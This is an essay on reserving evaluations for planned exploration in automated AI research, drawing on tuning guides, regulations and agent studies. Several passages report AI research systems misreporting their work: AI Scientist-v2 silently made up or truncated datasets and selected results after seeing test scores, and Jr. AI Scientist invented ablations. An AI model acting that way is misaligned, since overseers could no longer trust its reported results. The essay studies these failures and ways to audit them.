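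Agents also struggle to pursue an explanation when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the research questions of three published papers but not the findings. AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6% of the findings, depending on the language model. Station, in which several agents pursue their own directions and have to stick with them for a while, recovered 62.7%. It did worst, at 41.9%, on a question about how a type of neural network remembers and forgets. The agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead of explaining it. Experiments that a team sets aside for explanation can easily turn into more optimization unless the team also specifies what those experiments should measure.

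### Global designs in chemistry and machine learning

At least one agent system outside machine learning can run a global design. *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for separating the components of plant extracts, which its developers applied to ginkgo leaves. One agent generates the experimental design, another operates the laboratory equipment, and a third fits a polynomial to the results. The designs include definitive screening and Box-Behnken designs, which test three values of each setting, so they can detect curvature.

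Autoresearch, AI Scientist-v2, Jr. AI Scientist and The Agentic Scientist have no comparable stage. In the autoresearch comparison and in Li's campaign, researchers added the random configurations as a baseline for judging the search.

van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, propose to close this gap for agents that invent optimization algorithms. Such agents, they write, rarely reveal why a generated algorithm works. In their plan, a language model proposes algorithms, a second step runs many configurations on a range of problems, and a surrogate model attributes the differences in performance to components and settings. The findings then guide the next round of proposals. Software for the second step exists, but the complete loop is a proposal.

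A program that an agent can freely rewrite does not come with named settings and known ranges, unlike a chemical process, where the temperature might be set between two limits.

### When there is no fixed space to fill

The most serious objection to a reserve in automated research is that nobody can spread evaluations evenly over all possible programs. A Latin hypercube needs a list of settings and a range for each, but an agent that edits code can add a component that was not on the list. For this reason, the autoresearch table has no spread for the agent that edited the code. In Li's campaign, the agents combined features from three backbones, an option outside the original design space. In The Agentic Scientist's document project, the decisive component did not exist when the search began, so no initial block could have varied it.

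Ferreira and colleagues partly address this by extracting the settings from the code. Their program parses the training script and collects every top-level variable whose name is in capitals and whose value is a plain number or piece of text. This produced the 14 settings without anyone choosing them. People still had to choose the ranges, such as 4 to 24 for the number of layers, with a default of 8, and any importance figure depends on those choices.

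The extraction finds only settings written in this form. It misses a number inside a function, or a design decision that takes 20 lines of code. If an agent later adds a named setting, parsing the script again can find it, but the earlier trials have no value for it. Sometimes one can fill in the missing value, because a program without a component often behaves like one with the component switched off.

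A fixed search space leaves out more on some tasks than on others. On autoresearch, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that could change anything in the script reached 0.9770 bits per byte. TPE reached 0.9768 by varying only the 14 settings, so the fixed space seems to have left out little. But in the document project, a block that varied only the original program's settings would have missed the change that nearly doubled the accuracy.

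Another option is to spread the work over ideas instead of settings. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model sorts all the ideas proposed so far into clusters and ranks them. The model then decides whether each parallel branch of the search should pursue a promising cluster or a neglected one. A team could reserve one branch in five for neglected clusters. The system also checks whether the code implements the intended idea and, if it doesn't, corrects the description before recording the result. However, the system redraws the clusters in every round, so there is no stable region for a sensitivity index to describe. A single attempt may also be a poor test of an idea.

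The problem becomes easier once the search is over, because the final program has a fixed list of parts. An agent can compare it with the initial program, as the agent in The Agentic Scientist does, and turn each difference into a switch. Up to 11 switches fit into a 12-evaluation Plackett-Burman design, which would also detect two components that can replace each other. Some combinations may not run, for instance when one component needs the output of another, and each missing row weakens the design. The switches also cover only what ended up in the final program. To learn about an idea that the search dropped, the team would have to go back and develop it.

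## Fields and guides that already ask for planned exploration

Few automated research systems plan experiments to find out how settings affect performance. Some guides for human engineers recommend such experiments, and some regulations require them. The least binding of these sources is a voluntary online guide, and the most binding is US nuclear law.

### Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook

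Five researchers and engineers wrote the Playbook, a guide to training neural networks that Google publishes online. They describe it as their opinions at the time of writing and invite readers to propose alternatives. In its main chapter, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, they advise engineers to spend most of their time learning about the tuning problem and comparatively little lowering the error.

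The final aim is still the best possible model. An engineer who knows which settings matter and which interact can fix the others and search a smaller space. Exploration also helps prevent a team from adopting a useless change just because the best run happened to include it.

Each round of experiments starts with a question, such as whether more layers would lower the error. The team then gives every setting one of three roles. The number of layers is a *scientific* setting, because the question is about its effect. The learning rate is a *nuisance* setting, because the team has to tune it separately for each number of layers to make the comparison fair. The team might treat the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) as a *fixed* setting, but then the answer may hold only for the function it chose.

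Suppose that at a learning rate of 0.01, a network with five layers has an error of 23% and one with eight layers has an error of 25%. At a learning rate of 0.003, the errors are 24% and 22%. A team that fixed the learning rate at 0.01 would conclude that more layers hurt. If the team tuned the learning rate for each network, it would compare 23% with 22% and conclude that more layers help. An ablation that changes only the number of layers keeps the learning rate fixed, as in the first comparison.

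To show such results, Google recommends an *isolation plot*, which gives the best result found at each value of the scientific setting, whereas a partial dependence plot gives the average. The isolation plot therefore shows how well the system could do with another value if the team retuned the other settings.

This plot can mislead when it uses results from an ordinary search, which tries some values more often than others. Suppose a setting has no effect, and results vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 100 results is on average 2.5 points better than the mean, but the best of two is only 0.6 points better. If the search tried one value 100 times and another twice, the plot would show a difference of about 1.9 points due entirely to the number of attempts. Google therefore tells engineers to sample the scientific settings uniformly, whichever search algorithm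 they use.

### Why Bayesian optimization comes last

For the exploration phase, the Playbook recommends *quasi-random search*, which is a space-filling design under another name. Google's software uses a scrambled Halton sequence.

Google's *Quasi-random search* gives several reasons for planned exploration. The results don't influence which configurations the program tries, so the team can switch to another measure of performance afterwards without rerunning anything. Bayesian optimization concentrates its trials around the optimum for the old measure. Results from quasi-random search are also easier to interpret. If the best of a set of evenly spread configurations lies at the edge of a range, the range is probably too narrow. After an adaptive search, the same pattern might only mean that a few unlucky early trials steered the program away from the middle.

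Parallel computing is another reason to plan exploration. If a team runs 200 evaluations in four batches of 50, Bayesian optimization can use earlier results only three times. Google says that a quasi-random search with twice the budget is very hard for adaptive algorithms to beat, especially when evaluations run in parallel. It calls this evidence anecdotal and adds that Bayesian optimization sometimes wins by a wide margin, as it did on the numeric tasks in *mlr3mbo*.

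Google recommends using Bayesian optimization for a final search, with as large a budget as possible, once the team understands the problem. So its advice to put most of the effort into exploration is about people's time, not the number of evaluations. A team could use 40 evaluations for exploration and 160 for the final search and still follow that advice.

The Playbook is based on experience and doesn't compare teams that explored first with teams that optimized from the start. One of its examples shows how much luck affects small searches. Google tuned an image classifier in 100 trials and resampled the results to simulate smaller budgets. The best error varied much more between searches of six trials than between searches of 20. Even with 20 trials, the gap between lucky and unlucky searches was probably larger than the variation from retraining the same configuration, which was around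 0.1 points on an error of about 23%. So retraining the best configuration from each of two search spaces is not enough to show that one space is better.

### US banks

Official requirements often concern computer models instead of physical experiments. Banks, for example, use statistical models to price securities and assess credit risk. In OCC (2011), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told banks to check how small changes in inputs and parameters affect a model's output, where appropriate. It recommended varying several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, and testing extreme values to find where the model breaks down.

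Under this guidance, management also needed a clear plan for using the results. If a model proved unstable, the bank could modify it, rely on it less, limit its use or replace it. People with no stake in the model had to do the validation or at least review it critically.

Three federal regulators withdrew the guidance on April 17, 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends testing and independent criticism but doesn't mention sensitivity analysis. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving.

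The regulators attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. They don't say whether sensitivity analysis had helped banks, so the change is not evidence that the old recommendation failed. It does show how easily regulators can drop a recommendation that exists only in guidance.

### The European Commission's impact assessments

The European Commission estimates the effects of proposed laws, often with simulation models. Its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) tells staff how to analyse the uncertainty in these estimates. It describes one-at-a-time analysis, which usually tests each input at its lowest and highest plausible values, and global analysis, which varies all uncertain inputs together.

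A global analysis has six steps:

1. Choose the results that matter for the decision.
2. List the uncertain inputs, with help from experts and, where appropriate, interested parties.
3. Give each input a probability distribution.
4. Draw a sample of input values from these distributions.
5. Run the model on the whole sample.
6. Calculate the sensitivity indices and the uncertainty of the results.

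The third step determines the region to which the indices apply, and the Commission suggests considering extended peer review for this step. It also warns that the same model can give different sensitivity results in two impact assessments because their assumptions and data may differ.

In the Commission's example, analysts estimate the cost of an accident at a planned chemical plant by running a model about a thousand times. With 95% confidence, the cost is between €2 billion and €20 billion. The stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance, engineering variables for 15% and the weather for most of the rest. If each run took an hour, 1,000 runs in sequence would take six weeks. The Commission therefore suggests using surrogate models, which it calls emulators, when a model takes a lot of computing.

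The obligation is fairly weak. According to LUMSA's *EC - Better Regulation Toolbox 2021*, a page from an Italian university, staff have to apply only the tools linked to requirements in the Commission's guidelines, its working methods or political commitments. The Commission asks modellers to try to identify the main causes of their results, but accepts that they may lack the resources to do this for very complex models. It also notes that analysts commonly change one input at a time because this takes fewer resources, although the results can be inaccurate or insufficient. A team can therefore report a sensitivity analysis that has missed every interaction between inputs.

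The Commission sometimes shortens or skips the whole procedure, and its tool on sensitivity analysis has no effect on a law without an impact assessment. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's use of urgency exemptions for a package of changes to corporate sustainability rules, according to *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, an article from EEB, a network of environmental groups. In April 2026, the Commission announced a reform of its lawmaking procedures. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, accuses it of legitimizing curtailed impact assessments. The Commission plans to bring the reform into its *Better regulation toolbox* gradually, and the toolbox's contents page still listed the tool on sensitivity analysis in August 2026.

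### Design spaces for medicines

Drug manufacturing is the closest official parallel to a reserve, because companies explore a real process and get something in return. The rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017). ICH is an international body through which drug regulators and industry agree on guidelines. This version dates from 2009, and the agency still lists it under *ICH Q8 (R2) Pharmaceutical development*.

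A company that applies for approval of a medicine has to describe how it will make the product. At a minimum, it has to identify what is critical to quality and justify how it will control those factors. It may also propose a *design space*, a set of combinations of process settings and material properties that it has shown to assure quality. If the regulator approves the design space, the company can move within it without further review. Moving outside it counts as a change and normally requires a new regulatory procedure.

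One example in the guideline is granulation, in which a manufacturer turns powder into larger grains before pressing tablets. Two settings affect how well the tablet dissolves, and the target is more than 80%. The second setting can range from 0 to 1.5 when the first is 46, and the first can range from 43 to 54 when the second is 0.8.

An engineer who varied one setting at a time might combine these results into a rectangle, from 43 to 54 and from 0 to 1.5. But the acceptable range of each setting depends on the other, so some combinations in the rectangle may fail. For this reason, a list of ranges from experiments on single settings doesn't count as a design space. The rectangle in the guideline runs from 44 to 53 and from 0 to 1.1, and covers only 60% of the area of the engineer's rectangle. The company can also use the full curved region, which allows more freedom but is harder to work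 with.

The company can choose its methods. The guideline mentions formal experimental designs, continuous measurement during production and prior knowledge, and says that the knowledge gained matters more than the volume of data. It recommends that the company report which settings it considered, which it included and why, and which it never varied. Finding out where the process fails can be helpful but isn't required, so an approved design space may contain little information about failures.

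Companies narrow down the possible settings before they run experiments. In one example, a team diagrams about 30 possible influences on a tablet, ranks them by risk using earlier data and experience, and runs designed experiments only on the most important ones.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle management* shows how planned exploration can give a company more freedom to adjust a process. In one version of its blending example, the process runs at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes, and the company has to notify the regulator if it changes either number. In another version, the design space allows any speed from 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and any time from 15 to 25 minutes.

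ICH Q8(R2) describes practice as typically lying between a minimal approach, which often tests one variable at a time, and an enhanced approach, which uses multivariate experiments. It gives no figures on how many companies propose a design space.

### Safety calculations for nuclear reactors

US law requires appropriate sensitivity studies for every simulation model that companies use to show that a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling would work (eCFR, *Appendix K to Part 50*, version current on August 13, 2026). These models simulate accidents in which a large pipe breaks and the reactor can lose the water that cools its fuel, so emergency systems have to replace it.

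The studies have to cover how the model divides the reactor into cells, the physical processes assumed to dominate, and the values of parameters over their applicable ranges. The company has to justify any of these choices that the results are sensitive to.

The rule doesn't specify a statistical method or whether companies must vary several parameters together. It is more precise about some individual inputs, such as the discharge coefficient, a number that determines how fast water escapes through the break. The company must try at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0. If the results suggest that the fuel casing would get hottest at a lower value, the company must extend the range until it finds the maximum temperature. The Playbook has a similar check for the edge of a search space, but the engineer uses it to look for the best result rather than the worst.

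Compliance gives a company no extra freedom, but under the accompanying rule, as published in 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could restrict a reactor's operation if its calculations didn't conform. The rule applied to companies that held or sought a licence. For the calculations, they could either follow Appendix K or use a realistic model with an explicit analysis of its uncertainty.

### What they prescribe

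| Text | Who should follow it | Method for exploring settings | Share of effort | What compliance earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning Playbook | Anyone who finds it useful | Quasi-random search | Most of the working time | Better decisions about what to tune |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | None | None | No direct reward |
| EU toolbox | Commission staff who use models | Global analysis, if resources allow | In proportion to the initiative's importance | A more transparent assessment |
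| ICH Q8(R2) | Companies that want a design space | Any that covers combinations of settings | None | Freedom to change the process within the space |
| Appendix K | Reactor companies that use these models | "Appropriate" studies over applicable ranges | None | Calculations the regulator can accept |

None of these texts recommends reserving a fixed share of the evaluations for exploration. Only the Playbook recommends a definite share of anything, and that is a share of the engineer's time, which an outsider could hardly check. Counting evaluations in a search record is much easier.

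### Features that suit automated research

The easiest idea to adopt is the list of settings that nobody varied. It takes no evaluations, and it shows an engineer which "what if" questions cannot be answered from the record. An agent could compile the list for its final program by comparing all the versions it ran. It would have to check what the code did, because configuration files can be wrong, as they were about pooling in Li's campaign.

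The nuclear rule on sensitive choices is also useful because it connects exploration to a decision. If 40 reserved evaluations show that only the learning rate and the number of layers matter much, the team has to justify those two values and can spend less time on the other eight. However, a small or careless study detects fewer effects, so the team has less to justify. Suppose a setting changes the error by 1.5 percentage points, and single results have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the noise level is known, a balanced two-level design detects the effect at the usual 95% level about 74% of the time with 12 evaluations, but only 32% of the time with four. A rule of this kind therefore also has to specify how precise the study must be, or let someone other than the team decide.

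The 2011 bank guidance offered a partial solution by recommending independent reviewers with the authority to challenge a model's developers. Reviewers of automated research would also need the raw results to catch invented ablations like those that appeared in tests of Jr. AI Scientist.

The Playbook's three roles carry over well to agents because they don't require a permanent list of settings. An agent can choose a new question and search space in each round. Google considers this necessary even for human teams, since the next change to the program may shift the best learning rate. The fixed settings also make clear where an answer may not hold.

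### Features that need a stable process

A design space is beneficial when the process stays in use. A factory may make the same tablet for years, and its owner avoids a regulatory procedure every time it adjusts the process within the approved region. Suppose that without a reserve, a machine learning team would spend five evaluations checking its system after each change of settings. After eight changes, a reserve of 40 evaluations would have saved as many evaluations as it used. A team that maintains a model in daily use may well make that many changes, but a research agent that writes up the winning program and starts a new project probably won't.

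A design space is also hard to present when there are many settings. ICH Q8(R2) suggests plotting two settings at a time and repeating the plot for high, middle and low values of the others. This takes three plots for three settings, but with 10 settings, a single pair would need 3⁸ = 6,561 plots to cover every combination of the other eight. The company can use equations instead, but a team with 40 evaluations would have to get the equations from a surrogate model.

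Drug companies can shorten their list of settings because they know a lot about similar processes. An agent that has just invented a component has no such experience, and if it therefore leaves the component out of the exploration, the study will miss the part of the program that most needs explaining.

Results from a small process may not hold for a large one. Under ICH Q8(R2), a company that explores at small scale has to justify applying the results to full production. A similar problem arises when an agent tunes a small network and recommends the same settings for a large one. Even a thorough exploration of the small network can't show whether those settings will work on the large one, so the team would need to evaluate the large one at least a few times.

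## Whether automated research could be required to keep a reserve

A laboratory, funder, journal or regulator might one day require automated research systems to keep a reserve. The argument for such a requirement depends on five claims:

1. Search records leave important "what if" questions open.
2. A reserve answers enough of them.
3. The search can spare the evaluations.
4. Someone will use the results.
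5. An outsider can check that the team kept the reserve.

A team that keeps a reserve by choice doesn't need the last claim to be true, but a requirement depends on it, because a rule that nobody can check would mostly burden honest teams.

### What agents leave untested

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent through more than 100 attempts to improve an image-recognition network. The agent's brief listed sensitivity analyses with several random seeds as a possible direction, but the agent never proposed one on its own and tended to propose variations on its latest success. In *Athanor* (2026), agents trained a raw language model to the level of its maker's finished version, and they also settled early on one recipe.

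Someone who can still run the system can often fill such a gap after the search, unless the model is too expensive to train twice, but a reader who has only the published result has no way to fill it. The first claim is therefore strongest for results that other people have to rely on but cannot reproduce.

Agents also do some of this work without a rule. The agent in the image-recognition project almost always followed a success with an unprompted ablation of the new component. It left out tests far from its current best design, which a spread-out reserve would supply.

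### Enough answers at a tolerable cost

With 10 settings, 40 spread-out evaluations show roughly how much each setting matters by itself, but they can miss narrow peaks and combinations of many settings. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested whether such coverage helps developers predict the best model size for a larger computing budget. It compared four ways of choosing small training runs, using the results to predict the best size for 20 times as much computing. Random search and two grid-based methods gave accurate predictions, but CARBS, a form of Bayesian optimization that accounts for how much computing each run takes, gave poor ones because its runs clustered around good configurations.

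Spread-out runs were not better for everything, since CARBS came closest to the true curve of the lowest loss achievable with each amount of computing. CARBS also led early in the search for good configurations, but random search found better ones as the budget grew. All these runs were predictions from a model fitted to more than 1,000 real training runs per benchmark, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

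The benchmark experiments suggested that reserving a fifth of the budget loses 5% to 10% of a search's advantage over random search. Some agents waste far more than a fifth of their budget. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents on nine prediction tasks with tabular data in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*. Only 55% of the programs that one agent wrote ran without errors, partly because it kept rediscovering the same bugs. When the researchers gave all branches of its search a shared list of known bugs, the figure rose to 79%. In 200 attempts, that would mean about 49 more working programs, compared with the 40 attempts that the reserve would use.

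A team could use those 49 programs for more searching, so the reserve would still take away from the search. The agents also ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, and stronger agents probably have less waste to recover. But a laboratory that has not looked for such waste has little basis for claiming that it cannot spare 40 evaluations.

### Would anyone use the results?

This is the weakest of the five claims. When Au and colleagues gave their agents the results of a data analysis directly, the agents tended to ignore them. People may not read such results either. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda, predicts that human attention will become the scarce resource as agents do more of the research.

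A rule could get around this by making a decision depend on the reserve. For instance, the next search could drop every setting whose effect is too small to matter, or an agent could be allowed to claim that a component caused an improvement only if the reserved results agree. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which describes a protocol for agents that model physics data, distinguishes checks that can block a run from checks that people only observe. A reserve would belong among the blocking checks, so that the system cannot start its paper until all 40 results are in.

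### Four possible rules

The table applies four kinds of rule to the running example of 10 settings and 200 evaluations. The precision target requires the team to measure each setting's main effect to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence.

| Rule | Evaluations | What an engineer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a fifth of the evaluations over the space | 40 | Rough effect of each setting over its range |
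| Meet a precision target for named effects | 16 if the noise is 1 point, 64 if it is 2 | Those effects, as precisely as agreed |
| Publish the full search record | 0 | What the search tried, and where it has gaps |
| Ablate the winner | 11 | Effect of each single change to the winner |

A fixed share of the budget is easy to count, and the team knows in advance how many evaluations it will take. But the share doesn't depend on what the team needs to know. For example, 40 evaluations are plenty for studying three settings but not many for 50.

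A precision target sets the number of evaluations by how small the margin of error must be. The adaptive version of BOBAX also uses one to decide when to stop working on its plots. In a balanced two-level design with N evaluations, the margin of error of a main effect is about 4σ/√N, where σ is the noise. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of evaluations needed, from 8% of the budget to 32%. Someone also has to name the effects in advance, so the rule doesn't cover questions that come up later.

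Publishing the record requires no evaluations, and *Athanor* shows that a large project can do this. Its record covers 500 jobs and links every score to the recipe that produced it. But publishing a record does not fill the gaps in it.

Ablation needs one evaluation for each setting and a fresh measurement of the winner, but it misses components that can replace each other.

A sensible first rule would require both the record and the ablation, since together they use only 5.5% of the budget and many systems already do something similar. Only the spread-out block shows what happens in regions the search did not explore, so teams whose results others will reuse in new conditions have the most reason to add it.

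### Following the letter of the rule

A team that resents the rule can comply with it and learn almost nothing, most simply by narrowing the ranges. On the autoresearch task, a team could register a range of 7 to 9 layers instead of the 4 to 24 that Ferreira and colleagues used, and still run 40 evenly spread evaluations. If a setting has a linear effect, narrowing its range to a tenth reduces the setting's contribution to the variance to a hundredth.

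An auditor can compare the registered ranges with the search record. If the search tried 12 layers, a registered range of 7 to 9 was too narrow. This comparison doesn't catch a search that also stayed within the narrow range, so the rule also needs a minimum width, such as half to double the default.

Ranges can also be too wide. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues tuned learning rates and other settings separately for 13 types of component in a language model in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). Unless they carefully adjusted the limits by hand, either every random configuration failed because training became unstable, or the limits excluded the best values. A team could waste its whole reserve this way, by accident or on purpose. A few pilot runs before registration would reveal the problem, and the rule could require a minimum number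 of usable results.

A team might also vary settings it knows are irrelevant and leave the learning rate fixed. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the reserve to cover every setting the search varied. A program that extracts settings from the code, like the one in the autoresearch comparison, gives a list the team did not choose.

Each of the other rules has its own loophole:

- **Precision target:** A team can repeat evaluations with the same random seed. If the hardware then gives identical results, the measured noise is zero and two evaluations per setting seem to be enough. The repeats need different seeds.
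- **Full record:** A team can run unwelcome trials on another machine and leave them out. A log that the computing cluster writes automatically is harder to edit than one that the agent writes.
- **Ablation:** A team can replace each component with something absurd, which makes every component look essential. Resetting it to its value in the initial program avoids this.

A research system can violate a reserve requirement without bad intent. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two research systems complete datasets and instructions for loading them. In five of 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. A reserve run on an easier dataset would look normal in a table of results.

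### A list that anyone can recompute

A Sobol' sequence makes part of the audit simple. Before the search starts, the team registers the settings in a fixed order, the range and scale of each, the number of points, the software version and the seed for scrambling the sequence. This information determines all 40 configurations. Afterwards, the auditor runs the same software and compares the resulting list with the team's record. The comparison reveals any configuration that the team skipped or changed, and failed runs stay on the list as failures.

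The choice of scale can substantially change the experiment that a point specifies. The third point of an unscrambled Sobol' sequence in two dimensions is (3/4, 1/4). If the first coordinate stands for the number of layers, from 4 to 24, the configuration has 4 + 0.75 × 20 = 19 layers. If the second stands for a learning rate between 0.005 and 0.2, a quarter of the way along is 0.054 on a linear scale and 0.013 on a logarithmic scale. A team that left the scale open could choose between these two quite different experiments after seeing early results.

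It could also generate lists from 1,000 seeds and register the most convenient one. To prevent this, the rule can require the seed to come from a number that becomes public only after registration, such as a lottery draw.

A correct list proves that the team reported the right configurations, but not that it ran them, so the auditor can rerun a few. If 10 of the 40 results are invented, four randomly chosen reruns have a 70% chance of including at least one, and eight have a 92% chance. The auditor also needs to know the noise level to tell an invented result from a real one that differs from its rerun by chance.

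Auditing by reading is much less exact. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find four kinds of flaw in automated research, such as selecting results after seeing the test scores. Half of the projects had the flaw in question. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, finding 78% of the flaws but raising a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. At those rates, if only one project in 10 had a flaw, about 78% of the alarms would be false. A newer model might do better, but comparing two lists of numbers doesn't depend on judgement.

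The registered points can also test explanations that someone offers later. Suppose a paper states that doubling the number of layers lowers the error by 5 percentage points on average. The search may have tried many layers only in combination with other good choices. The registered points cannot have this bias, because the team fixed them before it had any results.

For a fair test, whoever writes the explanation should do so before seeing the reserved results. Luo and colleagues found that research systems readily use results they can see. They gave AI Scientist-v2 five candidate projects and arranged the results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test results. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials. When the test results agreed with the training and validation results, it never chose the candidate that was worst on all three.

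Keeping a reserve sets the search back further if the results are sealed, because the search can no longer use them. A team could seal only 10 of the 40 results, but the test would then be weak. If the other settings make results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the high and low halves of one setting has a standard error of 1.6 points with 40 evaluations and 3.2 points with 10, so a team with 10 sealed results could not reliably distinguish a 5-point effect from no effect.

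### Do results from small models carry over?

The easiest way to weaken a required reserve is to run it on a tiny model. For the largest models, no other kind of reserve is affordable, so the value of requiring one depends on whether settings have the same effects in large models as in tiny ones.

The best values often carry over if the team adjusts them by known rules. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the settings, without further tuning, to training runs that used about 600 times as much computing. They observed that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the training time, so a run four times as long needs half the learning rate. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the best annealing ratio, the share of training spent lowering the learning rate, stayed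 about the same across model sizes.

Without suitable rules, settings tuned on one model can fail to transfer to another. In *Chimera* (2026), which studies image-generating models, the best learning rate under the standard rules changed as the models grew, so a value tuned on a small model was wrong for most of the others. The error also distorted the researchers' estimate of how large a model should be for a given amount of computing.

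Even when a setting's best value stays the same as models grow, the setting may matter less. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned each type of component separately, their 50-million-parameter model reached the same loss 2.3 times as fast, but their large model only 1.32 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that some newer training algorithms were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the usual one on models with under a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

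Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured this loss of sensitivity by training language models with random settings. The share of configurations that came close to the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A team would need 37 random trials with the smaller model, but only 10 with the larger one, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration. A reserve run on small models will therefore tend to exaggerate how much the settings matter in larger ones.

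There are exceptions. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, examined what happens when a transferred learning rate is slightly wrong. They plotted loss against the logarithm of the learning rate, which gives a valley with the best value at the bottom. After they adjusted for the general trends in loss and learning rate, the curvature of the valley changed with the model's width n as

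n^κ

If κ is negative, the valley is flatter in wider models, so errors matter less. With a popular set of scaling rules, κ was −2.64, so doubling the width made the valley about six times flatter. But removing the rule for scaling attention scores made κ strongly positive. When the amount of training data grew with the model, adding weight decay brought κ close to zero for most sets of rules. Each configuration was run only once, on models of up to about a billion parameters.

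Some effects even change direction. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how often a model should see the same data. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million, 24 were clearly better. In the image-recognition project, a technique that blends pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in a network with 5.8 million parameters and raised it by 0.77 points in one with 22 million. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* attributes this partly to the larger network's harder dataset, which had 100 classes instead of 10. The reversal is still a problem for a reserve, because real projects often change the data and the model together.

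The same question arises with training time. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) took programs that agents had found in 10-minute trials and trained them for an hour. One program reached in 30 minutes a quality that took the reference program 46 minutes. These programs had a substantial advantage, but it did not last indefinitely.

Reserve runs on small models give reasonably good evidence about learning rates and similar settings if the team uses tested scaling rules. They give poor evidence about how to use the training data and about techniques that help only large models.

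### A reserve for a frontier training run

The developer of a frontier model may train it only once at full size. A fifth of the runs can't be reserved when there is only one, so the rule has to set the reserve as a share of computing power. Even with small models, a direct search for the best learning rate over trillions of words or word fragments is prohibitively expensive, according to *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026). Its method therefore extrapolates first from short runs to long ones and then from small models to large ones.

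If the training data grow in proportion to the model, the computing needed for a run grows with the square of the number of parameters. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computing as 64 runs with 134 million. By the same rule, a run with 100 billion parameters takes as much as 10,000 runs with one billion.

| Reserved runs | Share of the cost of one 100-billion-parameter run |
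|---|---|
| 40 with 1 billion parameters | 0.4% |
| 4 with 10 billion parameters | 4% |
| 40 with 10 billion parameters | 40% |

The first two rows together come to 4.4%. The developer could spread 40 runs over the whole space at one billion parameters, then use the four larger runs for a baseline and the three changes that seemed most important. If an effect kept its direction and changed little in size over a tenfold increase in parameters, the developer would have some reason to expect it in the full model. If it reversed, the developer would know not to rely on it.

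Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model at a similar scale. They fitted trends to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked those trends at 134 million. The design that normalizes before each block was better over the sizes they tested. It was predicted to stay ahead at larger sizes if both designs were assumed to eventually approach the same lowest loss. If each was assumed to have its own lowest loss, the other design appeared to overtake it.

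They used at least 128 configurations for each design and size, many more than the 40 reserved above. In a separate test, 16 configurations per size were too few to show how the best loss improves with scale, and only 256 gave an accurate estimate. A reserve of 40 can still show which settings have large effects, since that takes less precision than predicting the best loss.

The choice of performance measure also limits what small models can show. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they have had a lot of training. On such a benchmark, every setting tested in the reserve would seem irrelevant. The developer has to use a measure that changes with the settings even in small models, such as the loss on new text.

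A reserve of this kind therefore cannot show how the finished model would have performed with another learning rate, but it can support a statement such as "this change helped at one billion and 10 billion parameters, on these data". *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* recommends labelling every finding with the model size, dataset and training length used to test it, and retesting the most important findings whenever these change. A rule for frontier developers should require those labels too, since without them readers could mistake a result from a tiny model for one about the finished system.

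### Who could impose a rule

A laboratory could most easily impose a rule on its own agents. Au and colleagues tried to make an agent spend more of its budget on tuning, either by adding instructions to its prompt or by changing the scores the system used to choose which program to develop further. Both methods improved results on seven of nine tasks. The aim was better performance rather than explanation, but the experiment shows that a laboratory can redirect its agents' effort. If the reserve is a registered list of configurations, an ordinary script can run it without involving the agent. The agent in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* negotiates its plan of experiments with the user before it starts, which would be a natural time to agree on the reserve.

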